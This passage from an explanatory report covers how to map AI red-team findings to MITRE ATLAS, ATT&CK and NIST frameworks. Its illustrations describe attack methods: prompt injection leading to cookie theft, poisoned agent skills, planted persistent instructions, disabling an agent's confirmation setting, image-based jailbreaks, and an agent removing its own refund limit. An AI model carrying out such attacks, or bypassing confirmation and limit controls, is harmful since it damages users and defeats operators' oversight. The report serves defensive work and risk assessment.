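Splitting the attack into steps shows where a fix would help. Training Lena to refuse such requests would only make step 5 less likely to succeed. Lenovo could stop the attack more reliably at step 7 by making the support page display saved messages as plain text and never run them. MITRE's related mitigation, M0033, is to validate an agent's inputs and outputs with software outside the agent. Lenovo acknowledged the flaw and said it had taken corrective action.

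Steps 10 and 11 describe what an attacker could have done with the cookie. MITRE's wording makes this clear, but their labels look the same as those for the first nine steps. Someone who counted only the labels would think the researchers had demonstrated all 11. The shop should add a field that marks each step as observed or possible.

### The OpenClaw investigation

One finding can show where to interrupt one attack. Several mapped findings can show whether different attacks depend on the same technique, and MITRE looked for this in its investigation of OpenClaw. OpenClaw, formerly ClawdBot, is an AI assistant that people run on their own devices and contact through messaging apps. It can carry out tasks without continuous supervision. On 9 February 2026 MITRE (2026) published an analysis of four attacks from the previous two and a half weeks:

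- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages on the public internet, some with no login. The pages gave access to credentials for other services and, in at least one case, full control of the isolated environment in which the agent ran.
- The same researcher published a poisoned "skill", an add-on that other users could download. It recorded more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, but the researcher had exploited flaws in the skill registry to make it look trustworthy. The ATLAS case study records only 16 users who ran it in the first eight hours.
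- Another team showed that one click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the user's computer.
- The security company HiddenLayer built a web page that planted lasting instructions in the agent, so that an attacker could keep sending it commands.

MITRE mapped each attack to ATLAS and joined the steps into a single graph. Common techniques included direct and indirect prompt injection, getting the agent to use its tools, and changing the agent's configuration. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) calls the techniques that attackers rely on "chokepoint techniques". A defence against one of them might interrupt several attacks. In the one-click attack, for example, the attacker switched off the setting that asks the user to confirm actions. If the agent's configuration had been harder to change, the attack would have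 failed at that step, and other attacks that depend on changing it might have failed too.

Four attacks are too few to show which techniques are most likely in practice. MITRE's report calls them incidents, but the ATLAS case studies classify all four as exercises, and two came from one researcher. A common technique is a chokepoint only if attackers have no easy way around it. For example, an attacker who can't change the configuration might still misuse a tool that runs without confirmation.

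The investigation also found gaps in the available defences. MITRE listed mitigations for three techniques, one of which was changing the agent's configuration, as "Still Under Investigation". By July the red-teaming entry, M0035, covered configuration changes. In it, MITRE advises teams to attempt unauthorised changes, then improve access controls, approval procedures, monitoring and ways to restore a trusted version.

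MITRE reported seven new techniques that it called unique to OpenClaw. They may not stay unique for long, since other agents also store credentials and have settings an attacker could change. OpenClaw's maintainers have since used ATLAS in their draft *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, which covers the agent, its messaging channels and its skill marketplace. This lets them and outside testers describe attacks in the same terms.

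The kettle shop could use MITRE's method on a smaller scale. If 12 of its 20 findings involve the refund tool, adding limits to that tool is probably a better first fix than making 12 changes to the system prompt. The shop should still test the other eight separately, because those limits wouldn't affect them.

### Which layers fit

Findings from the integration layer fit ATLAS best. ATLAS has entries for planted documents, poisoned memory, misuse of tools and theft of data through an agent. Its step-by-step case studies also suit attacks that pass through several components. Failures without an attacker, such as an accidental double refund, don't fit even at this layer.

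At the unit layer, ATLAS covers jailbreaks (T0054) and inputs that get past a classifier (T0015), but it has no entry for a model that refuses harmless questions, such as how to clean a kettle. A unit test may also produce a failure rate across hundreds of questions, which a technique number can't convey.

Security findings usually fit ATLAS when someone has carried out an attack, because ATLAS covers poisoning, supply-chain attacks and stolen credentials as well as prompt attacks. They fit less well when testers find a weakness that nobody has exploited, such as an unsecured database of customer conversations. Testers can then label only the ways an attacker might use the weakness.

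Responsible-AI findings fit ATLAS least well, because all 16 tactic definitions begin with "The adversary is". ATLAS includes harm to people under T0048, but only as the impact of an attack. For example, MITRE applied T0048's sub-technique for harm to users to a case in which researchers planted instructions in calendar invitations and got Google's Gemini to control lights, windows and a boiler in someone's home.

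If a tester uses a jailbreak to get dangerous wiring advice from the shop's assistant, the jailbreak maps to ATLAS technique T0054. No technique fits when the assistant gives the same advice to a customer who asked an honest question, because there is no adversary. A report organised only by ATLAS number would leave out the customer's case, even though it may be the more serious one. The shop has to record such findings under another reference, such as NIST's guidance.

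### The boundary with ATT&CK

The usual rule is to map an attack to ATLAS when the target is an AI system and to ATT&CK when the target is an ordinary computer system, even if the attacker uses AI as a tool. Anthropic followed this rule when it studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The account holders had used AI as a tool in their attacks, so Anthropic mapped their techniques to ATT&CK.

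The boundary between ATLAS and ATT&CK has become less clear. On 13 October 2026 MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK. The release notes, *Updates* (2026), mention both "AI-focused" and "AI-enabled" techniques among the additions to the part that covers business systems, which now has 227 techniques. ATLAS also includes many ordinary techniques that an attacker could use to reach an AI system, such as searching published technical material about the victim. Agents blur the boundary further because they are AI systems that hold passwords and run programs. The security company Trellix mapped attacks on OpenClaw to ATT&CK, whereas MITRE had used ATLAS for its own investigation.

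Many ATLAS entries link to an ATT&CK counterpart, but the links can become outdated. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic in two (*Updates*, 2026). According to the security company SCYTHE, the new tactics are Stealth, for hiding from defenders, and Defense Impairment, for disabling their protections. Stealth kept the old number, TA0005, and the July edition of ATLAS still links its single Defense Evasion tactic to that number. If an attacker switches off an agent's confirmation setting, a tester who follows the link will arrive at Stealth, although Defense Impairment describes the action better.

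When both ATLAS and ATT&CK describe a stage of an attack, the shop can label it with both, noting which release of each catalogue it used. An attack like the one on Lenovo's chatbot might have an ATLAS label for the prompt injection and labels from both catalogues for the stolen cookie. The shop's security staff, who may already sort their alerts by ATT&CK number, could then find the cookie theft without learning ATLAS. The shop should count that stage only once in its totals so that the same theft doesn't look like two findings.

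## How do findings map onto NIST guidance?

If a supplier tells the kettle shop that it has "mapped its findings to NIST", it could mean any of three documents. NIST's attack taxonomy sorts attacks on AI by type. The Generative AI Profile lists risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) lists results an organisation should achieve when it manages AI risks. One finding can match entries in all three, so the shop should ask which document the supplier used, and which edition.

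| Document | What an entry describes | Example | Failures without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack taxonomy (AI 100-2) | A kind of attack | NISTAML.015, indirect prompt injection | Outside its scope |
| Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | A risk, with suggested actions | Information Security | Included |
| AI RMF 1.0 (AI 100-1) | A result to achieve | Measure 2.7, on security and resilience | Included |

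The shop can therefore use the Profile or the AI RMF for findings that ATLAS doesn't cover, such as dangerous wiring advice given to an honest customer.

### NIST's new word for AI

NIST now writes "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", as an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to do.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses the new term "SI agents" for systems that take in information and act on their own towards a set goal. The definition doesn't depend on how capable a system is, so the shop's refund assistant would qualify, even though "superintelligence" elsewhere usually means AI that far surpasses people.

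According to the same document, NIST's AI centre CAISI, which ran the agent hijacking tests, is now called CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

| Older name | Newer name |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence (AI) | Super intelligence (SI) |
| US AI Safety Institute, then Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
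| *Adversarial Machine Learning*, AI 100-2 | Same title, SP 2400-102 (draft) |
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 (draft) |

NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is its old AI topic page under a new title, but it still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework". It is therefore worth searching for NIST guidance under both "AI" and "super intelligence".

### The attack taxonomy

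The taxonomy's forerunner was *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft by Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019). Four of the five people who wrote the draft worked at MITRE, but the current taxonomy classifies an attack as a whole, whereas MITRE's ATLAS describes it step by step.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by five features: the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle when the attack happens, the attacker's goal, the attacker's access, and the attacker's knowledge of the model. In the example of the kettle review with planted refund instructions, the system is generative and the attack happens after deployment. The goal is an integrity violation, which means making the system serve the attacker's purpose instead of its intended one. The scammer has "resource control", the ability to change material that the model will read, and probably knows little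 about the model.

Each kind of attack also has an identifier, and the planted review's is NISTAML.015. The index lists this identifier under availability, integrity and privacy because planted text can serve any of these goals, so the shop should also record the goal, which here is integrity (NISTAML.02). If the review had made the assistant send out another customer's address, the goal would be a privacy compromise (NISTAML.03), and the shop could add NISTAML.039, which covers leaks from private resources the model can reach.

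Vassilev has said that one reason for adding the index in 2025 was to allow precise references to attacks and defences. The index is still much coarser than ATLAS. Its half on generative AI has 13 different attack entries, whereas ATLAS had 101 techniques in July 2026. Jailbreaks share NISTAML.018 with direct prompt injection, while ATLAS separates the two. A team that wants to count jailbreaks separately needs the ATLAS label or its own field.

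The index also omits NISTAML.016 and NISTAML.017, which the document uses to mark passages on planted text that makes a system slow or unusable. A company that built its list of labels from the index alone would miss both.

Findings from one product may fall under both halves of the taxonomy. The shop's assistant is generative, but its abuse filter is a classifier, which belongs to the half on predictive AI. Rewording an insult to get past the filter is evasion (NISTAML.022).

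The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues mostly excludes ordinary software flaws because it covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. For example, it has no entry for a database without a password, like those at Sears Home Services.

The taxonomy lists possible defences for each group of attacks, so it can help the shop fix problems as well as label them. For indirect injection, Vassilev and colleagues advise designers to assume that attacks may succeed, and suggest measures such as using several models with different permissions. The shop could have one model read reviews and another handle refunds, and allow only fixed types of information to pass between them. By design, the taxonomy doesn't cover how much risk to accept or whether to launch, so the shop needs other guidance for those decisions.

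### A new edition for agents

On 9 November 2026 NIST released a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102, with comments due by 18 December. NIST (2026) described the draft's focus as attacks on agents and ways to reduce them. The draft has a general index and a new, separate index of attacks on agents.

The 2025 edition has only a two-paragraph section on agents, in which Vassilev and colleagues wrote that research on agent security was still at an early stage. A team testing an agent therefore had to use labels written mainly for models. For the planted review, the label NISTAML.015 covers how the instructions arrived but not the refund tool that carried them out.

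A separate index for agents should help with findings like this one. Vassilev and colleagues still organise the draft as a whole by type of method, life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The shop should keep the 2025 identifiers as its main labels until NIST finishes the new edition, because entries in a draft can change. It could put the draft's labels in a second field and update them later. A red team with agent findings that fit no entry has a good reason to comment on the draft before the deadline.

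### The Generative AI Profile

Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024) wrote the Profile as a companion to the AI RMF. The two documents share the main title *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, so they are easy to confuse. A NIST profile applies a general framework to a particular technology, industry or purpose. This one covers generative AI in any industry.

Executive Order 14110 required NIST to produce the Profile, but NIST did not withdraw the document when President Trump revoked the order.

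The Profile describes 12 risks. Seven mainly concern what a system produces:

- CBRN Information or Capabilities, meaning help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- Confabulation, or false statements made with confidence
- Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content
- Harmful Bias and Homogenization
- Information Integrity, which includes disinformation
- Intellectual Property
- Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content

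The other five are Data Privacy, Environmental Impacts, Human-AI Configuration (how people and the system work together), Information Security, and Value Chain and Component Integration (problems with parts from other suppliers).

Lists of the 12 risks on other websites can be out of date. AI Alliance, an industry and research group, lists one as "Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization", which is its name in the 2024 draft. FINOS, a financial software foundation, uses the final name, "Harmful Bias and Homogenization", on its *NIST AI 600-1* reference page.

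The planted review belongs under Information Security. Value Chain and Component Integration fits better when the provider has supplied a tampered model. If the shop applied that label to every finding about its rented model, the label would no longer help anyone find supplier problems.

Some findings need two labels. If a planted review makes the assistant reveal an address, the Information Security label covers how the failure happened and the Data Privacy label covers the harm. The Profile mixes causes and harms in one list, so totals by risk can count one finding twice. Microsoft's separate fields for weakness and impact avoid this double counting.

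An invented two-year warranty and false advice about wiring are both clearly Confabulation. Accurate instructions for opening a kettle fit NIST's risks poorly. They could lead to an electric shock, but they aren't Confabulation, and Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content mainly concerns violence, self-harm and crime. For findings like this, the shop should record the nearest risk, if any, and explain the danger in its own words.

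After describing the risks, the Profile suggests actions to manage them, in tables that each cover one subcategory of the AI RMF. Every action has an identifier, a description and a list of the risks it addresses. For example, GV-1.6-001 is the first action under Govern 1.6, which covers keeping an inventory of AI systems. To find actions relevant to the planted review, the shop can check the Measure 2.7 table for those that list Information Security.

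The Profile appears unchanged since July 2024, so it predates most of the large public tests of agents. A team that relied only on its suggested actions could miss attacks through tools and memory.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST released the AI RMF, which has four functions, in January 2023. Govern covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and culture. Map covers understanding how and where people will use a system, and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing and monitoring. Manage covers deciding what to do about the risks and doing it.

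The word "map" can cause confusion because it has two meanings here. A red team maps a finding by labelling it, usually after a test. An organisation should begin NIST's Map function much earlier, when it considers whether to build the system.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. The subcategories describe results, such as having documented a risk, so a finding is evidence about whether the organisation has achieved one. Four subcategories of Measure 2, which covers the evaluation of "trustworthy characteristics", are especially relevant to red teams.

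| Subcategory | Subject | NIST's wording for the result | A finding it would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 2.6 | Safety | "demonstrated to be safe" | The assistant gives advice that could electrocute someone |
| Measure 2.7 | Security and resilience | "evaluated and documented" | A planted review triggers a refund |
| Measure 2.10 | Privacy | "examined and documented" | The assistant reveals another customer's order |
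| Measure 2.11 | Fairness and bias | "evaluated and results are documented" | Customers who write in dialect get fewer refunds |

For safety, the organisation has to show that the remaining risk is within the limit it has set and that the system can fail safely. For security, privacy and fairness, these subcategories require only an evaluation and a record. The shop could document that its assistant pays scammers in half of all tests and still satisfy Measure 2.7. A reader who sees the label "Measure 2.7" therefore knows that someone tested security, but not what they found.

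The safety requirement, Measure 2.6, is stricter, but each organisation sets its own risk limit under Map 1.5. A shop that tolerated one dangerous answer in 100 could meet Measure 2.6 with an assistant that another shop would refuse to launch, so readers need to see the limit as well as the Measure 2.6 label.

For the planted review, the shop would use several entries besides Measure 2.7. Under Map 5.1, it would record how likely the attack is to work and how much money it could cost. Map 4.2 calls for a record of the controls on each component, and the missing check on where refunds go should appear there as a gap. Measure 1.3 calls for assessments to involve internal experts who weren't the system's front-line developers, independent assessors, or both, so the person who built the refund tool shouldn't be the only one to test it.

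The shop then prioritizes the risk under Manage 1.2 and chooses a response under Manage 1.3, which lists four options. The shop could mitigate the risk by allowing refunds only to the original card, transfer some of it through insurance, avoid it by removing the refund tool, or accept small losses. Under Manage 1.4, it documents the risk that remains. If half the attacks still change what the assistant tells customers despite the new refund check, the shop should include that in the documentation.

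A security repair can improve results under Measure 2.7 but worsen them under Measure 2.11. For example, an assistant changed to refuse more attacks may also refuse more honest customers who write in dialect. Vassilev and colleagues warn of similar trade-offs among resistance to attack, accuracy and fairness, so the shop should rerun its fairness tests after a security repair.

Some risks are too rare or too hard to test. Measure 1.1 calls for organisations to document what they won't or can't measure. The shop could document its provider's training pipeline and very rare harms this way.

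On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of its SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the successor to AI RMF 1.0, for public comment. The diagram published with the announcement has the same four functions, so they seem likely to remain. The subcategory numbers may change, so a label such as "Measure 2.7" should also include "AI RMF 1.0".

### Other drafts that affect red teams

Several other NIST projects cover parts of the same work, and most are unfinished.

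The Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) supplements NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing cyber risks, so it belongs to a different family of guidance from the Generative AI Profile. Farmer and Abutouq report in *Cybersecurity Insight*, a note from the law firm Wilson Elser, that NIST released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026, with an initial public draft to follow. Because the December text was an early draft, its labels are a poor basis for a permanent record.

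NIST is also preparing overlays, which adapt its SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. According to ai-era.pages.dev's *NIST AI 600-1*, an unofficial set of notes from early 2026, NIST published an outline of the overlay for predictive AI on 8 January. Overlays for generative AI and agents were planned but had no dates. They could be more useful to the shop than another list of risks, because engineers can build and test a security control.

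On 24 November 2026, CAISSI released a draft on measuring uplift, SP 2400-801, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027 (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). Uplift is how much AI adds to what people could do without it. It matters most for misuse findings, and an attack success rate doesn't measure it. A model that answers 40% of harmful questions may provide little uplift if the answers are in any textbook, while a model that answers 2% could provide a lot.

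NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The report covers attacks as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST plans to update its guidelines on responding to cyber incidents, and lists the division of responsibility between model developers, deployers and users among the matters that need clarifying. The shop can't yet rely on NIST to settle who should do what if the rented model causes a loss, so it should agree on this with its provider in advance.

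The other document, by NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's rules or security measures. Instructions from an attacker count as instructions, so the planted review would not be a control incident. An agent that removed its own refund limit during a test without being told to could be one. The attack taxonomy would not cover that failure because there is no attacker. Red teams that test agents should therefore record whether anyone, including an attacker, told the agent to do what it did.

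### Voluntary guidance and certification

All three main documents are voluntary. Vassilev and colleagues add that the taxonomy "does not establish any legal standard" and gives no one a legal defence. NIST warns that the actions in the AI RMF are not a checklist. An organisation may select the categories that suit its needs and resources, so two companies can say they use the framework while doing very different amounts of work.

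NIST does not certify companies, products or red teams against any of these documents. A supplier that calls itself "NIST-certified" for AI risk management is therefore wrong, although a private company may have issued it a certificate.

Commercial tools may make this harder to see. One of Vassilev's reasons for the 2025 index was to help industry build products that check compliance. Such a product can show that a team labelled each finding, but NIST hasn't approved the result. Other organisations publish tables that match NIST's entries to their own lists of controls. The Secure Controls Framework, for instance, matches GV-1.6-001 to its control on asset inventories and describes the relationship as "intersects with", which means that the two overlap but meeting one doesn't guarantee meeting the other.

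A contract can still make voluntary guidance binding on those who sign it. If a large retailer agrees to sell the shop's kettles only if the shop follows the AI RMF, the shop should ask which subcategories the retailer means, what evidence it wants, and whether it will still accept the use of version 1.0 after NIST completes version 2.0.

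## What does a mapping look like, and what does it prove?

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five cases from Microsoft's red team in enough detail for others to label them. They label each case with ATLAS or ATT&CK entries but no NIST ones. Adding the NIST labels makes it easier to see what a mapping records and omits.

### Microsoft's five cases

In one case, the team tested a model that accepts both text and pictures. The model usually refused to help with illegal activities when testers typed the request, but often complied when the request was part of a picture. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute this to insufficient safety training.

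In another, the team studied whether a scammer could automate fraud with an advanced language model. Testers used a jailbreak to make the model accept this goal, then connected it to speech software so it could talk with a victim. This was a proof of concept, and the paper reports no trial on real victims, so the financial loss and identity theft it lists are only possible harms.

Testers also played chatbot users who had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice or talked about harming themselves. The paper explains the method but doesn't report how well the chatbots responded. The red team was still working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidelines for such tests. For each scenario, the guidelines give examples of acceptable and risky behaviour and sort the possible harms by severity.

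Testers looked for gender bias in an image generator by asking for pictures of people in ordinary roles, such as a secretary and a boss, without mentioning gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people by hand. The paper reproduces four of the images but gives no totals. Fifty images can reveal a strong bias but not a slight one, because a measured share near one half has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Judging bias also requires choosing a standard for comparison, such as an even split or the real share of women among secretaries.

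The fifth case is a conventional software flaw. An AI application that processed video used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a program for handling video files. An attacker could upload a malicious file that made the server send requests to internal systems, which outsiders can't normally reach. This is called server-side request forgery. The developers installed a secure version and cut the component off from the network. This is the only one of the five cases where the paper describes a repair.

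### The cases in one table

Labels in bold come from the paper by Bullwinkel and colleagues. The other labels come from applying the four layers and NIST's definitions to the paper's descriptions. A cell is empty where no label fits.

| Case | Layer | ATLAS or ATT&CK entry | NIST attack class | Profile risk | AI RMF 1.0 subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-based jailbreak | Unit; responsible AI | ATLAS **T0040**, **T0051** | NISTAML.018 | Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Measure 2.6 |
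| Scam automation | Unit; responsible AI | ATLAS **T0040**, **T0054** | NISTAML.018 | Information Integrity | Measure 2.6 |
| User in distress | Integration; responsible AI | ATLAS **T0040**; **"LLM Roleplaying"** (no number) | | Human-AI Configuration | Measure 2.6 |
| Gender bias in images | Unit; responsible AI | ATLAS **T0040** | | Harmful Bias and Homogenization | Measure 2.11 |
| Server flaw in a video application | Security | ATT&CK **T1595**, **T1190**, **T1068** | | Information Security; Value Chain and Component Integration | Measure 2.7 |

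T0040 is access to a model through its API, T0051 is prompt injection, and T0054 is a jailbreak. The three ATT&CK entries cover scanning a target, exploiting a public-facing application, and exploiting a flaw to gain higher privileges.

Another labeller could reasonably choose different labels for several cells. The paper's heading describes the picture case as a jailbreak, but the ATLAS label for that case is prompt injection. The scam case has the jailbreak label, although in both cases the testers got a model to break its own rules. NIST uses a single identifier for both, so this disagreement doesn't arise in the NIST column.

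The Profile has no risk named for fraud. The nearest is Information Integrity, which covers disinformation, since a scam depends on making someone believe a falsehood. The layer of the distress case is also uncertain, because the paper calls the system a chatbot, which suggests an assembled application, but then discusses how language models respond.

### What the empty cells show

Three of the five cases have no NIST attack class. The distress and bias cases involved no attack, and the video flaw is an ordinary software fault of the kind NIST's attack taxonomy mostly excludes. The empty cells reflect the taxonomy's limits and don't indicate how serious the failures are. A company that reported only findings with an attack class would omit the case of the person talking about self-harm and the one flaw that the developers are known to have fixed.

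Some of the filled cells are less informative than they look. The only ATLAS label on the gender bias case is T0040, which means that somebody used the model through its interface, as any customer's software does. A supplier could therefore truthfully say it had mapped its bias findings to ATLAS even if the mapping recorded nothing about bias. T0040 appears on four of the five cases and makes up four of the six numbered ATLAS labels.

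The distress case has a similar problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues place "LLM Roleplaying" under Defense Evasion, an attacker's aim of avoiding detection or protective measures, but a grieving user isn't trying to evade anything. The label seems to describe the testers, who were playing a part. Someone who sees only the label might picture a manipulative user.

The AI RMF column has no gaps, mainly because its subcategories cover very broad qualities. Measure 2.6, on safety, covers the picture, the scam and the person in distress, even though these three failures need different experts and different fixes.

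The labels also don't explain why a failure happened. For the video flaw, the paper gives an entry from the Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's public list of software weaknesses, so a programmer can look up the usual remedies. For three of the other cases, it records the weakness as insufficient or improper safety training, which gives a developer little idea of what to change.

The paper doesn't give the ATLAS release or a failure rate for any of the five cases. The cases use three different ATLAS techniques, about 3% of the 101 in the July 2026 edition. That percentage doesn't measure how thoroughly Microsoft's red team works, because Microsoft chose the cases to illustrate lessons from more than 100 products.

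### Does wide coverage mean good protection?

If a supplier tells the kettle shop that it has tested 90% of ATLAS, the shop may conclude that the assistant is 90% safe. Computer security teams have long been tempted to make the same mistake with ATT&CK. In 2026 MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense published several studies of this problem.

The studies are about detection rules, which search a computer's logs for signs of an attack. Teams label each rule with the ATT&CK technique it is supposed to catch, then colour that technique green on a chart called a heatmap. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) explains why a green square can mean very little.

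An attacker can carry out most techniques in more than one way. For example, one ATT&CK technique is creating a scheduled task, which makes Windows run a program at a chosen time. Attackers can do this with several tools, and each leaves different traces in the logs. Feffer calls each way of carrying out a technique an "implementation". If a technique has eight known implementations and a team's rules detect two, the technique's implementation coverage is 2/8, even though its square on the heatmap is green.

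Feffer also measures each rule's quality by its robustness and precision. Robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid the rule. A rule that looks for a particular file name is not robust, because an attacker can rename the file. Precision is how well the rule separates attacks from normal activity. A rule can have one quality without the other. For example, a rule that detects a step every attacker must take is robust, but it is imprecise if honest staff often take the same step.

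One of the case studies, *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test*, applied these ideas to 144 rules that use Windows security logs. The Center concluded that ATT&CK labels alone don't reveal the depth or quality of detection. Its follow-up used the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China. A set of rules could cover a high share of the group's techniques and still miss many implementations, be easy to avoid, or be prone to false alarms.

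*Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (Markovic, 2026) reports research on a much larger collection of 14,652 detections. Of these, 47% needed fixing, and one in three relevant ATT&CK techniques had coverage gaps. The exact percentage depends on what the researchers counted as needing a fix. But a broken rule keeps its label, so a heatmap drawn from labels would look the same before and after the repair.

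Implementation coverage also has weaknesses. The Center used a language model to break down ATT&CK's descriptions and a public library of attack tests into a list of implementations. A score of 8/8 therefore means the rules detect every implementation on the list, but an attacker may invent another. The score also depends on how finely the list separates implementations. Merging two undetected ones would raise 2/8 to 2/7 without improving any rule.

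As Feffer describes it, the Center's calculator analyses the text of the rules and doesn't launch attacks. A sound rule will still miss an attack if someone forgot to collect logs from the affected server. A red team can find that kind of failure by carrying out the attack and checking whether an alert appears.

### How far this carries over to ATLAS

In AI red teaming, marking an ATLAS technique as covered usually means that the team has tried the attack, whereas a green square on an ATT&CK heatmap means that defenders have a rule for the technique. An attempt is better evidence than the existence of a rule because it produces a result, but the mark doesn't show how many ways the team tried the attack or what happened.

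If the kettle shop's testers plant instructions only in reviews and target only the refund tool, they have tested one of the assistant's 48 pairs of entry point and tool, but they can still mark indirect prompt injection (T0051.001) as covered.

A complete list of implementations is also harder to write for AI. Windows offers a limited number of ways to schedule a task, but people can word an instruction in endless ways and in any language, so a fraction like 2/8 can't account for them all. Testers can instead count the entry points, tools and languages they tried, and sample different wordings within each.

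A system may hold up under variations that nobody has tested. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The developers had done the later stage of training, including safety training, only in English, yet refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. Whether they carry over to languages with much less training text remained an open question. The shop should therefore test any gap in coverage before counting it as a failure.

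The number of attempts matters more for AI than for most detection rules because a model's answers vary. Suppose two suppliers both mark indirect prompt injection as covered:

| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Entry points tried | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Attempts | 10 | 600 |
| Improper refunds | 0 | 12 |
| What this shows about the failure rate | Could be as high as 26% (95% confidence) | About 2% across these attempts |

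Supplier A reports fewer failures but knows much less than Supplier B, which can also tell the shop which entry points led to the 12 refunds. A customer who compared their coverage would see no difference, and one who compared the number of failures found might choose the wrong supplier.

The concepts of robustness and precision apply well to the shop's filters. A filter that looks for known phrases is not robust. One that blocks every review mentioning money would be harder to get around but imprecise, because it would also block honest customers' reviews about price.

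Testing techniques one at a time can also miss attacks that combine them. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an operation in which testers learned about an application's internal functions, then used indirect prompt injection and code execution to extract private user data. A team that tried each technique separately could have found little damage and marked them all green in the mapping.

The studies of implementations by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense concern ATT&CK. Its work on ATLAS has included reusable attack scenarios, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots. In May 2026 the Center described code that lets teams run these scenarios on different models. It planned to release the code publicly and connect it to Caldera, MITRE's tool for simulating attacks. With such scenarios, the shop could repeat an attack after each change to its assistant and compare the results,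 though the scenarios would cover only the variations somebody had written.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has tested a related assumption, that attackers who use more techniques are more dangerous. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers the activity of 832 banned accounts. Staff summarised what each account had done, extracted the techniques from the summaries and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations across all 14 tactics.

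Guru and colleagues also gave each account holder a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines the threat the person seemed to pose, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. They added these factors because multiplying them, as many risk formulas do, would make the total zero if any factor were zero. Someone who has built working malware deserves attention even if there is no known victim. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

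The number of techniques was only weakly correlated with the risk score (0.27) and explained only about 7% of its variation. The number also differed little by skill. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

The kind of technique was more revealing. Most people used the model to prepare, for example by writing malware, which 560 of the 832 did. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one computer to others inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for everyone. A chart that gives each technique an equal-sized square does not show this difference.

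ATT&CK had no entries for the kind of autonomy the model had in the highest-scoring case. In that case, a person or group ran an espionage campaign against government and other important targets in several countries, and received the maximum score of 100. The campaign involved 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts used. Guru and colleagues say the software built around the model set the campaign apart, because it let the model chain the stages of an attack together and decide what to do next with little human help.

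Yet all 13,873 observations fitted an ATT&CK category. Gaps in Microsoft's table are visible as empty cells, but this mapping was complete and still left out what Guru and colleagues considered most important. That is partly because they extracted techniques from the summaries, so anything that wasn't a technique had little chance of becoming an observation.

The study covers 832 accounts, but its case for autonomy as the main difference rests heavily on one campaign. Anthropic designed the risk score itself, partly from signals from its own safety classifiers. It selected the accounts because it had enough detail to map them, so people whose activity was hard to describe may be missing. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

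The study also concerns people who use AI to attack ordinary systems, so it doesn't directly test ATLAS. Its warning about counting techniques probably still applies, because ATLAS has the same structure.

Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories to ATT&CK for autonomous behaviour, and Anthropic has discussed this with MITRE. Another option is to keep the techniques as they are and record separately how they fit together. The Center's Attack Flow project already turns evidence from an incident into a sequence of steps, but the sequence doesn't show whether a person or a model chose each step. The kettle shop's testers could add a field to record this. If the assistant looked up an order, changed the address and issued a refund, they would note which actions the attacker had requested and which the assistant had chosen by itself.

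### Is red teaming security theatre?

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* warned in 2024, before any of these studies, that red teaming verges on security theatre when people offer it as the answer to every concern. A chart of ATLAS techniques could make the problem worse, because it looks like a measurement even when nobody has fixed anything.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about red teaming and try to address some of it by describing their own operations. The video flaw is their best evidence, since testers found a specific fault and developers removed it. The other cases are weaker evidence because they show that testers can find failures, or at least know how to look for them, but not that users became safer.

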